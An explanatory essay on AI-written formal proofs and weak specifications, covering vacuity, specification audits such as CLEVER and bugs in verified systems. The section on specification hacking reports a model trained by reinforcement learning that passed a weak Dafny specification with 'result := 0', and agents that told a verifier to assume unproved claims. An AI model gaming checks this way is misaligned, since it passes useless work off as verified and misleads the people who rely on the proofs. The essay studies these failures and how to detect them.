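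Fuzzing a library requires an entry point, a short program that takes arbitrary data and passes it to the library. Anthropic and Theorem used 239 of these entry points as the basis for proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property was that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (A memory-safety error is, for example, a read outside the memory that the program has set aside. An assertion is a check that programmers put in their code to stop the program if something supposedly impossible happens.) For an entry point P, the property is roughly:

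```
For every input x smaller than 64 MB:
    running P on x, on the modelled machine, ends in a normal exit
```

Only P changes from one proof to the next. People didn't have to specify what an image decoder or a font library should do, because the property was the same for all of these programs, that they should not crash. They could define that property and the machine model once and use them 239 times. The entry points were also part of the specification, because they determine which functions run and on what data, but OSS-Fuzz already had them.

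The proofs cover every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 of these, and even a very long fuzzing campaign tries a negligible fraction of them. If any of them causes a crash, the theorem is false and can't be proved until someone fixes the code. While working on the proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though Google's fuzzers had been testing the libraries throughout that time.

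The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, so a function that none of them calls could still crash. It also excludes inputs of 64 MB or more. The property does not require correct results, so a decoder that produces the wrong picture without crashing satisfies it, unless the programmers included an assertion that would catch the error.

The proofs are also limited to programs compiled for a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled version of Linux. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody needs to trust the compiler. But the same library compiled for another kind of processor is a different program, and most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 combined frontier models with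 expert human guidance to produce what they believe is the first published end-to-end proof about an ordinary x86 Linux program. Their proof covers one program and came a week after Anthropic and Theorem's work on 123 libraries.

### Errors in the checker

Since the Lean kernel bug of July 2026, important Lean proofs often go through several independent checkers, and a false proof would have to pass all of them. Faults also occur outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in native evaluation, a feature that runs compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step. For the same piece of text, Lean's ordinary evaluator returned that it was empty and native evaluation returned that it contained words. Anything can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers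 merged the main fix about three hours after the report and finished the rest within five days. People who receive a proof can guard against this kind of fault by checking which assumptions it uses. So far, errors in checkers have been much rarer than errors in specifications, and quicker to fix.

### What has become cheap

Writing the code and the proof now takes much less labor if the program already has a precise specification. The three modules for which Philipp kept records took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. seL4 took 20 person-years, and its far stronger guarantee explains only part of the difference. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that a model of the company's blockchain never accepts a transaction that cannot pay its fees. The company's engineers wrote the proof by hand in four person-weeks in July 2025. They would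 now expect agents to do more than 95 percent of it, though they haven't redone it.

Existing proofs also now take less work to move between proof assistants. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported CompCert, a verified C compiler written in Rocq, to Lean in six weeks. The agents had the original definitions and proofs to follow, so this was easier than verifying a new compiler. Microsoft engineers are rewriting the company's main cryptographic library in Rust and verifying it in Lean. One of them, Son Ho, said "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," as quoted in slides from June 2026 (Lean, 2026).

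AI-written proofs most clearly save work for two kinds of program. The first kind has output that depends only on its input and is already precisely specified, as with encryption algorithms, compression and processor instructions. For the second kind, people settle for a general property, such as never crashing, that takes little work to specify for each new program. Larger guarantees are also possible. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's code, but their 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that people have to trust. Easier proofs save little work for software whose requirements nobody has written down precisely, such as the graphical interface of Philipp's messaging client, because there is not yet a statement to prove.

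## How can code satisfy a specification and still be useless?

A specification can leave out so much that a program can do nothing useful and still be proved to satisfy it. Researchers have several ways to find such gaps automatically, but each misses some kinds.

### Four kinds of empty guarantee

A precondition may exclude every input. Suppose the search function from earlier required a list that strictly increases and contains k twice. No list meets both conditions, so the verifier has nothing to check and accepts any program. The set R_F defined earlier is then empty, which is the extreme case of a specification that is too strong. Trying to call the function from other verified code would expose the mistake, because no call could meet the precondition. Unverified code could still call it, but the proof would not cover any of those calls.

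A postcondition may be so loose that a trivial program meets it. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) mentions a function that should count certain parts of a string. Its specification required only that the count not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 would meet it. The loosest postcondition is "true", which every output satisfies.

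An invariant is a property that must hold in every state a system reaches, and it may hold only because the situation it covers never occurs. For example, a rule might require a train's motor to be off whenever its emergency brake is on. If a mistake in the sensor code prevents the brake from ever coming on, the rule holds in every reachable state, but the proof doesn't establish that the motor would be off if the brake did come on. The specification may be exactly what people want here, and the mistake is in the design or in the model of the system's surroundings.

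Finally, a definition may not mean what its name suggests. A reader who sees "coprime" in a postcondition will probably assume it means having no common factor above 1. One AI-written specification that Agarwal and colleagues examined should have required this but checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. If a definition named "coprime" contained that check, the postcondition would look right to anyone who didn't read the definition.

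### Vacuity detection in model checking

Hardware engineers encountered empty guarantees decades ago in model checking, where a program explores every state that a model of a system can reach and tests whether a property holds. In 2001, Ilan Beer and three co-authors published an efficient way to detect properties that pass for the wrong reason, such as an if-then rule whose "if" part never comes true. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits them with the concept, called vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) reports that researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa found that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

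The basic method is to make the property stronger and check it again. For the train:

```
Original:   whenever the brake is on, the motor is off
Stronger:   whenever the brake is on, false
```

The stronger property can hold only if the brake never comes on. If it also passes, the clause about the motor contributed nothing to the original result. More generally, Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. Later work extended the method to richer logics, and vacuity checking became a standard step in commercial model checkers.

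The method needs a system to check the property against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that it isn't clear how to define vacuity for a set of formulas when no system exists yet. That is the usual situation when people write the specification first and an AI system writes the code afterwards.

Once there is code, a similar trick works for preconditions. In *KaPilot* (2026), language models write specifications for Rust functions, and the Kani verifier checks them. After a successful check, the system adds the postcondition "false" and runs Kani again. No output satisfies "false", so the second run should fail. If it succeeds, no permitted input makes the function return, and the first check showed nothing about the function's output.

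A specification passes this test if its precondition permits even one input. A precondition that allows only the empty list would pass, although the function is useless for every other list. The postcondition "true" would also pass, because adding "false" to it still makes the second run fail.

Completely empty specifications also seem to be a small part of the problem. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written specifications for which Verus had accepted the code. It could prove that the precondition was always false or the postcondition always true in 104 cases, but test cases with known answers flagged 1,672. In one example, the specification for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so it accepted [9] for {[1, 2], [3]}.

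### The common-elements specification

Experts can overlook a gap of this kind even in two lines. The best-known example comes from a set of simple programming tasks for which language models had written Dafny specifications and code. The people who built the set reviewed each specification by hand and labelled it wrong, weak or strong. One task was to find the elements that two arrays, a and b, have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification that amounts to this:

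```
for all x:  if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b
the result contains no repeated elements
```

The reviewers labelled the specification strong, but Lahiri pointed out that an empty list satisfies it. An empty list has no elements, so the "if" part is never true and the rule holds for every x. A program that always returns an empty list therefore meets the specification, and the proof is very easy. Beer's group looked for the same kind of vacuity in hardware.

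The correction replaces the implication with a two-way one:

```
for all x:  x is in the result  if and only if  x is in a and x is in b
```

The original line only prevents wrong elements from getting in. The new one also prevents right elements from being left out. For a = [3, 4, 5, 6] and b = [5, 7, 4, 10], the common elements are 4 and 5, and the two versions compare as follows:

| Result | One-way rule | Two-way rule |
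|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Accepted | Accepted |
| [5, 4] | Accepted | Accepted |
| [4] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [5] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [ ] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [4, 4] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [6] | Rejected | Rejected |

The corrected specification still accepts the common elements in any order, which is too weak if the user wants them in the order of the first array.

Lahiri found the gap with an automatic method that needs tests but no program. Each test consists of an input and a correct output. The tool first asks Dafny to prove that the postcondition accepts the correct output. It then makes up to five wrong outputs, for example by dropping an element from a list or adding a random one, and counts how many the postcondition rejects:

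```
score = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried
```

The common-elements specification scored only 0.6 because it accepted [4] and [5]. The tool worked on 64 of the 153 specifications in the set, and its scores mostly matched the human labels. It also found at least two more specifications that were labelled strong but were too weak. One of these, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for the list [1, 5] it accepted 100 as well as the correct answer, 4.

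The results of output mutation depend on the tests and on the choice of wrong outputs. A postcondition that fails only on lists with negative numbers will get a perfect score if no test includes such a list. A random change may also produce an acceptable output, which the postcondition should accept, so a score below 1 doesn't prove a gap. Lahiri adds that the mutations should resemble real mistakes by people and AI systems. The method tests only the postcondition, so it can't reveal a precondition that excludes every input.

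Wang and colleagues tried to measure what tests miss by making 943 small changes to specifications that matched a reference. Their tests, which included invalid inputs as well as wrong outputs, detected 82 percent of the changes, including 334 of the 415 weakened postconditions and 46 of the 62 weakened preconditions. One undetected change removed the condition that a number N be above zero. Every invalid input in the tests also broke another rule, such as the requirement that the list have length N, so the weakened specification still rejected all of them.

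### Proving the opposite

Another way to test a formal statement is to try to prove its negation. If the proof succeeds, the statement is false and was written incorrectly. For the search function without the −1 case, one could prove that some permitted input has no acceptable output. This test doesn't catch vacuous statements, because they are true and their negations can't be proved.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean. One step assumes that 3^x = 5 and has a conclusion that contains the number 45. The researchers changed the 45 to 51, which made the step false, so a faithful translation would be false too. At the equation's real solution, x ≈ 1.465, the assumption holds and the altered conclusion fails.

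The translation model, Kimina, had correctly made x a real number for the original step, but it made x a natural number for the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The choice of type therefore created a precondition that nothing satisfies. Anything follows from such a precondition, so Lean accepts a proof of the false claim. Someone reading the translation would see the equation and the false conclusion, both translated faithfully.

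Cornish and colleagues found such cases by planting errors. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as correct, and had a language model alter each one to make it false. A translation model then turned both versions into Lean, and a separate model tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the altered version, the translation had silently corrected the error.

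All four models fine-tuned for translation did this often. Goedel, which was the best at translating correct steps, was also the most prone to silent correction. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training, since developers fine-tune translation models to produce correct Lean.

Cornish and colleagues' method would give a perfect score to a translator that turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1", even though this discards the content of the steps. The prover can also fail to prove or disprove a statement. Their results concern mathematical reasoning, not programs, though they suggest applying the method to formal specifications as well.

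### Comparing code, text and specification

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) looks for gaps by checking whether a function's code, formal specification and plain-language description agree. It runs two checks on each pair, six in all. In one, Dafny verifies that the code meets the specification. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one item from another alone, and the system compares the result with the original. To make these comparisons, it uses Dafny to try to prove two specifications equivalent, runs two versions of the code on sample inputs, or uses GPT-4 to judge whether two texts mean the same.

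Clover would probably catch the common-elements mistake. A capable model given the description "find the shared elements" should write the two-way rule, which Dafny could not prove equivalent to the one-way rule. The check that reconstructs code from the specification is less reliable, because a model may guess what the function is for and write the full version anyway. Sun and colleagues hide the function's name to make such guesses harder.

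On Sun and colleagues' own set of textbook programs, Clover accepted 87 percent of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. However, the three descriptions can agree and all be wrong. If the plain-language description is ambiguous and the model always reads it the same way, every reconstruction will match. Sun and colleagues therefore assume a description precise enough to determine the result for every input, which would be hard for most users to write.

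The equivalence score in *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) requires both that the code pass ordinary verification and that the specification allow no output except the one the code returns. To check the second condition, Dafny must prove that any value satisfying the specification equals the code's output. In one example, a function returns the larger of two numbers a and b, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 3 and b = 7, the code returns 7, but the specification would also allow 3 or 50, so the proof fails.

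A successful proof establishes that the specification determines the output for every permitted input. But many good specifications deliberately allow more than one output. The corrected common-elements specification would fail the equivalence check because it allows both [4, 5] and [5, 4]. A useless program can also pass. Code that always returns an empty list is equivalent to a specification that requires an empty list. Equivalence can't establish what the user wanted, so Zeng and colleagues add a step that translates the specification back into plain language for the user to confirm.

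### Specification hacking in training

These gaps matter more when an AI system gets rewarded for passing the verifier. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small Qwen language model to write verified Dafny code. Tan used 618 programming problems from the vericoding benchmark for training and held back another 265 for evaluation. The model wrote eight solutions for each problem. A solution earned 1 point if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing otherwise.

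Tan anticipated cheating. A solution got no reward if it changed the precondition or postcondition, or used a command that tells Dafny to skip the proof. The average reward on the held-back problems then rose from 2.2 percent to a peak of 58.1 percent. (Because of the points for compiling, this isn't quite a pass rate. The share of solutions that passed the verifier at the peak must have been between 53 and 58 percent.)

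Tan then read the solutions to five of the held-back problems, which the system had logged throughout training. The ones that passed were often very short, and they became more and more alike from one checkpoint to the next. For a problem called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's entire program was:

```
result := 0;
```

This is specification hacking, in which a model satisfies a weak specification without doing the intended task. The anti-cheating checks didn't stop it because the model hadn't changed the specification. In Philipp's SPARK project, by contrast, the agents told the verifier to assume what they couldn't prove.

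Tan also counts a second pattern as hacking. One specification defined a helper function that computes the remaining area of a farm, and required the program to return the same value as the helper. The model wrote a program that called the helper. This is bad for training, since the model learns nothing about writing algorithms, but the program returns the right answer, so it is still useful to a user, unlike the Cowbell program.

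To reduce the hacking, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every Dafny task in the benchmark for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. About half, 1,149 tasks, passed. Training the small model on these was much less successful. Its reward on held-back tasks rose from 0.3 to 24.7 percent, then fell to 9.7 percent by the end. Tan then trained a larger model that could try up to four times and see the verifier's error messages. By the end of training, it solved 31.1 percent of the held-back tasks.

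The lower rewards suggest that the filter removed many tasks with exploitable specifications. But it also removed the easiest tasks, which would have lowered the rewards anyway. The five logged problems are too few to estimate how much of the original 58.1 percent came from hacking. The filter uses a language model to judge whether a specification matches its description, so it can miss the same gaps that human reviewers miss.

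### Honest mistakes and optimisation pressure

A weak specification often does no harm if whoever writes the code is trying to do the intended task. A programmer looking for the common elements of two lists will return all of them, even though the one-way rule would also accept an empty list. The weakness matters only if the programmer makes a mistake that the specification allows. A system optimised to pass the verifier lacks this protection, because the programs that are easiest to write and prove may be ones that satisfy the specification without doing the task.

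A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that on each attempt a model has probability h of writing a program that does the task and passes the verifier, and probability g of writing one that passes only by using the gap. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted program is useless is

```
g / (g + h)
```

If a specification is faithful, no useless program can satisfy it, so letting a model try repeatedly is harmless. Suppose instead that the specification is weak, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing a useless program that passes and a 1 percent chance of producing an honest solution that passes. Half of the accepted programs are then useless. On a harder task, where the chance of an honest solution is only 0.1 percent, 91 percent are useless. Weak specifications therefore do the most damage when the honest solution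 is hard to prove, even if the model has no particular tendency to cheat.

Reinforcement learning also increases g. Tan's method compares solutions to the same problem, so the model learns from a group of solutions only if their rewards differ. If we ignore the points for compiling, the chance that rewards differ in a group of eight is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the probability that a solution passes. For a hard task with a faithful specification, p might be 1 in 1,000, and fewer than 1 percent of groups would be useful. If the specification has a gap, p might be 1 in 5, which would make 83 percent of groups useful. Early in training, the model would therefore learn mostly from tasks with gaps in their specifications.

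The pressure can also act on the specification, if a model writes that too. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for the postcondition "true" or the precondition "false". Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies could earn more than a meaningful one that doesn't. Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they compared two systems that write specifications and proofs with GPT-4o. Verus accepted the output of AutoVerus slightly more often than that of StarVerus, 77.0 percent of the time against 73.4 percent. But about one in eight of AutoVerus's postconditions was always true, compared with one in 250 for StarVerus. (Wang and colleagues had adapted AutoVerus, which normally works from a specification that somebody else supplies.)

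*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking during training from specification gaming after deployment, but notes that the first may often cause the second. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which cheating examples made up only 1 percent of the data in an early stage of training, yet led to severe hacking in later reinforcement learning.

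The detection methods are also less reassuring when a system optimises for passing the specification. If a specification rejects 95 of 100 plausible wrong outputs, it will probably catch an accidental error. But a system that tries many programs and keeps whichever one passes may find one that produces one of the other five outputs. Tan noticed the hacking by reading the model's programs, where a single line that returned 0 was easy to spot. People who review only the specification would not see that line, so they would have to notice that "at least zero" is too weak a requirement for packing cowbells.

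## How good are the specifications that experts write?

The proposals described so far assume that someone who knows the task and the specification language can specify the task correctly. The reviewers who labelled the common-elements specification strong presumably knew both, but they still missed a gap in two lines. In 2026, researchers at Aarhus University tested the assumption on a larger scale by auditing a benchmark that uses human-written specifications as the right answers. They found that about half of those specifications were wrong.

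### The CLEVER audit

CLEVER, which Amitayush Thakur and colleagues published in 2025, contains 161 small programming tasks adapted from a well-known set of Python exercises. Each has a plain-language description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A model must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification.

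Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agent systems on every task: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. They used the equivalence proofs to look for errors in the references:

1. An agent reads the description and writes a specification without seeing the reference.
2. A fresh agent receives both specifications and tries to prove that they are equivalent.
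3. If it can't, it reports why. Either it failed to find a proof, or the two specifications are different but defensible readings of the description, or at least one of them contradicts the description or the test cases. The agent has to support the last two verdicts with an argument, such as a counterexample.

Sosso and colleagues ran Claude, the strongest system, three times and inspected its arguments by hand. They counted a reference as flawed if any run found a bug in it. By this rule, 80 of the 161 references were flawed, and one more task relied on a faulty helper function. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which reviewed and accepted them all.

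The other two systems were not used to reach these verdicts, so their results are a check on Claude's. Between them, they marked the reference as at fault in 77 of the 81 flawed tasks. They also did this in 8 of the 80 sound tasks, mostly where the description could be read in two ways.

The equivalence test itself has a gap. It requires a proof that

```
for every program f:
    f meets specification P on every input
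    if and only if
    f meets specification Q on every input
```

If no program can meet either specification, P or Q, both sides of the equivalence are always false, so the theorem holds however much P and Q differ. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences. Requiring P and Q to agree on each input separately would prevent this.

### What was wrong with the references

In 48 of the 80 flawed references, the problem was in how the author had expressed the requirement in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 tasks, was to write "and" where "if … then" was needed, or the reverse. One function returns a remainder after division by p, which makes sense only when p is positive:

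```
Written:    p > 0  and  the result is the correct remainder
Intended:   if p > 0, then the result is the correct remainder
```

For p = 0, the written version rejects every result, so no program can meet it on all inputs.

Another 12 references lacked brackets, so Lean grouped their conditions differently from what the author intended. In the reference for a function that removes the vowels from a text, the rule about keeping consonants therefore doesn't apply when the result is empty, and a program that always returns an empty text satisfies the reference.

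Most of the other references described the wrong task, and in 21 cases the author had misinterpreted the description. The reference for an encryption function shifted letters in the wrong direction, so it specified decryption. Another was meant to define the median, but for lists of even length it gave the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers. For [1, 2, 3, 10], it gave 5.5 instead of 2.5.

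Some of these mistakes would be easy to find by running a few examples, but automatic tests have missed most of them. Sosso and colleagues mention an earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications with generated inputs and flagged only 18.

### Thirteen tasks with two defensible readings

In 13 other tasks, the reference was sound, but the agents never produced an equivalent specification because they interpreted the description differently. Two of these tasks involve selecting some of the elements of a list. The agents' specifications required the result to keep the original order, but the references didn't.

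In a more awkward case, the benchmark requires a function to return a root of a polynomial such as x³ + 2 as a fraction, but the only real root of this polynomial is −∛2, which is irrational. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact root, so no program could satisfy any of them. The human-written reference allowed a small error, although the description never mentioned one, because its author had noticed the problem that the agents missed at first.

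Sosso and colleagues also asked Claude to list all the admissible readings of 105 tasks for which it had no accepted specification from the previous run. It produced 290 candidates, of which only 15 matched a reference. Neither listing the possible readings nor the formal proof can show which one the author had in mind.

### Success rates on sound tasks

The best system completed 59 of 161 tasks from start to finish by CLEVER's own scoring. In the original 2025 evaluation, older models with a ten-minute limit completed one.

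Most of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues also let each system prove its programs against its own specification, and counted a success only if that specification was a valid reading of the description. They excluded four tasks with defects that no specification could repair, including one whose proof would require settling the Collatz conjecture. With the better of two runs counted, Claude succeeded on 96.2 percent of the other 157 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 90.4 percent and Kimi on 75.2 percent.

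These percentages are less certain than the count of flawed references, because the agents themselves judged whether a specification was valid and the CLEVER team's review didn't cover those judgements. A stricter figure comes from the 78 tasks with a sound reference and no other defect. GPT-5.4 proved a program correct against the reference in 92.3 percent of them, Claude in 89.7 percent and Kimi in 67.9 percent.

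### Bugs in verified systems

The tasks in CLEVER are exercises. For software that people built to be relied on, the evidence consists mainly of bug reports.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports 16 bugs. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

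Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost both. Three more were in the verification tools, and two of these could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs.

The remaining two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require that a request take effect exactly once. If the network duplicates a request to add 1 to a counter, the counter should go up by only 1, and IronFleet's code ensured this. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, the code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee, and they added a comment saying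 so. This disagreement between experts about intent resembles the 13 tasks in CLEVER.

The other specification bug was a simple mistake in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that anyone who sees a post about a photo can also see the photo, but it checked the post a second time instead, so the check could never fail.

Neither mistake caused wrong behaviour, because the programmers had written code that did more than the specification required. Ordinary testing would never have revealed either mistake, so counts of bugs found by testing probably understate specification errors.

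CompCert, the verified C compiler, has a similar record. In 2011 the Csmith project tested compilers on random C programs. According to kirancodes.me, it found errors in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor also lacked a limit on the size of one number, so the compiler produced instructions in which that number was too large to encode, and the assembler rejected them. CompCert's original theorem covered only whole programs. When researchers extended it to programs compiled in separate files, they found a two-file program that printed 2 instead of 0 when compiled with CompCert.

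### Cryptographic libraries in 2026

Cryptographic specifications should be relatively easy to get right, because a public standard defines what each algorithm must compute. HACL\*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, consists of 245,000 lines of verified code from which a compiler generates C and assembly. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in nine years its developers twice found bugs in its high-level specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code.

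Bhargavan, chief research scientist at Cryspen, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library that Cryspen maintains. Symbolic Software, a cryptography firm in open dispute with Cryspen, responded by publishing three bugs. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers.

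One of them is in a step that turns a small number y back into a larger one by multiplying by 3329/2^d and rounding. To round correctly when dividing by N, one adds N/2 first:

```
Standard:        ⌊(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋
Specification:   ⌊(3329·y + 1664) / 2^d⌋
```

The number 1664 is right for the opposite step, defined just above, which divides by 3329. Somebody had evidently copied it. For d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. (Symbolic Software states that the two disagree on every input for all five values of d that it lists. This holds for four of them, but for d = 11 both formulas give 0 when y = 0.)

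The program was correct, so a full attempt to prove that it met this specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the project's build settings made the verifier accept the proof without checking it, so the error remained from August 2024 to February 2026. The third bug, a false statement that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit, remained because of similar settings, although the project's documentation listed the module containing it as fully verified.

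*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from the same firm, extends the list to 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were the three already described and a wrong specification of a multiplication.

### Errors in the tools

A bug in a tool can affect many projects at once. For example, the runtime bug from the lean-zip test was in every version of Lean. When a program requested n bytes, Lean's runtime added 24 bytes for its own use, and for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum wrapped around to 23. A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) describes how one user's ordinary unit tests caught a bug in Lean's compiler that gave wrong results for 0 − x with 64-bit numbers.

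Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) report in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert. They consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit such a bug in a way that escapes both inspection and testing. Their argument assumes that the developers act in good faith, so it is less reassuring about an AI system that tries many proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed that an AI-assisted proof can exploit such a bug.

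The studies that give counts can be sorted as follows:

| Software | Specification | Environment or unverified code | Tool or build settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five of these 31 bugs are specification errors. Nobody counted how many specifications were right, so the figures don't show how often experts get specifications wrong.

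### Exercises and flagship systems

One objection to using CLEVER as evidence is that people writing 161 specifications have little reason to polish each one, whereas other researchers read and build on the specifications of a system like CompCert for years. HACL\* gives this objection some support, since two specification bugs found in nine years is a good record, even if users missed others.

Error rates also vary widely between benchmarks. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues had several provers work from the specifications and programs in CLEVER and VERINA, another Lean benchmark. The provers found errors in 17 of 49 CLEVER entries but only 6 of 189 VERINA entries. Some of these errors were in the programs. The provers also didn't see the task descriptions, so they would have missed a specification that was consistent but described the wrong task.

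The quality of a specification may depend more on how much it has been used than on how quickly it was written. CLEVER came with complete correctness proofs for only 4 of its 161 tasks, so nearly all of its reference specifications had never been used in a finished proof. Neither had the faulty parts of the ML-KEM specification, which a leading expert wrote with a public standard to follow.

Using a specification in a proof exposes only some of its errors. When Claude tried to write and verify programs against CLEVER's reference specifications, it blamed the specification in 44 of the 81 flawed tasks. In 34 others it produced a program and a valid proof anyway, more often when the error made the specification too weak. Fixing every reference that caused trouble would still have left about a fifth of all CLEVER tasks flawed. Sosso and colleagues found more errors by having someone else write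 each specification independently and comparing the two. None of the studies of verified systems did this, so the error rate in those systems' specifications remains unknown.

A second reply to the objection is that few future specifications will get years of expert attention. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that CompCert and seL4 earned trust through peer review and through other people building on them, and still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than the small community that used to scrutinise it can handle.

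The 1979 paper *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* argued that proofs about programs would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics, partly because real programs are so complicated to specify. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, discussing and reusing it, and few people would want to do that with a long, tedious proof about a program. Proof checkers have since spared people from checking such proofs by hand, but they haven't made real programs less complicated to specify.

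## Do mistakes about what was wanted cause most software failures?

A specification can only be as good as somebody's understanding of what the software should do. A common argument holds that this understanding is where most software goes wrong, so proofs about code attack the smaller problem. Berry (2004), in *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, gives a typical version: around 65 to 75 percent of all software errors trace back to the requirements and design phases. (Requirements are statements of what a system should do, usually in plain language, which engineers write before they design it.)

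Berry takes the figure from a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm, and it covers both requirements errors and design errors. A proof against a faithful specification would catch many design errors. So even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that most errors are ones a proof can't catch.

People who make this argument also tend to confuse three measures: the share of defects that requirements mistakes cause, the cost of repairing those defects, and the share of serious accidents that such mistakes cause. The case for blaming requirements is strongest for accidents.

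### Share of defects

Endres (1975), in *An analysis of errors and their causes in system programs*, studied the errors that IBM found while testing its operating system DOS/VS. According to Ghinda (2023), in *Bugs, errors and causes from an 1975 paper*, the system had about 500 modules, and 432 of the 740 reported problems were program errors. Endres attributed almost half of the errors to failures in understanding the problem, communicating it, or knowing the possible ways to solve it. But not knowing how to solve a problem is different from misunderstanding it. For example, a programmer might know exactly what a sorting routine should do but pick a method that fails on some lists. That mistake seems to belong in this half, and an attempted proof would expose it.

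Perry and Stieg (1992) later found a much smaller share. In *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, they surveyed the problem reports for one release of an AT&T system with at least a million lines of code. Requirements accounted for 4.9 percent of the reports, design for 10.6 percent and coding for 18.2 percent. Most of the rest were duplicates, false alarms and faults in the testing.

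Perry and Stieg then asked developers what had caused the design and coding faults. The developers attributed 7.4 percent to missing or ambiguous requirements. Together with the faults that came directly from requirements, these make up about a fifth of all requirements, design and coding faults.

But that share rises from a fifth to more than a third if mistakes about what was wanted include faults that the developers attributed to a lack of knowledge, meaning that they needed to know something and didn't realize it. These made up another 17.8 percent of the design and coding faults. The answers are also rough, because the developers gave them from memory, up to nine months after the repair, and nobody could check them.

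Other studies sort faults in ways that don't fit the comparison. *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) analysed a medium-sized satellite software project. The largest class of faults, 39 percent according to Perry and Stieg, involved interfaces between parts of the program. An interface fault may come from two teams that understood a requirement differently, or from one programmer who passed two values in the wrong order.

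The SSH error described earlier would be just as hard to classify. The standard was clear, but the AI agent swapped two of the values it hashed. Perry and Stieg sorted faults by the phase in which they arose, which would make this a coding fault. A scheme based on whether the programmer understood the requirements might count it as a requirements error.

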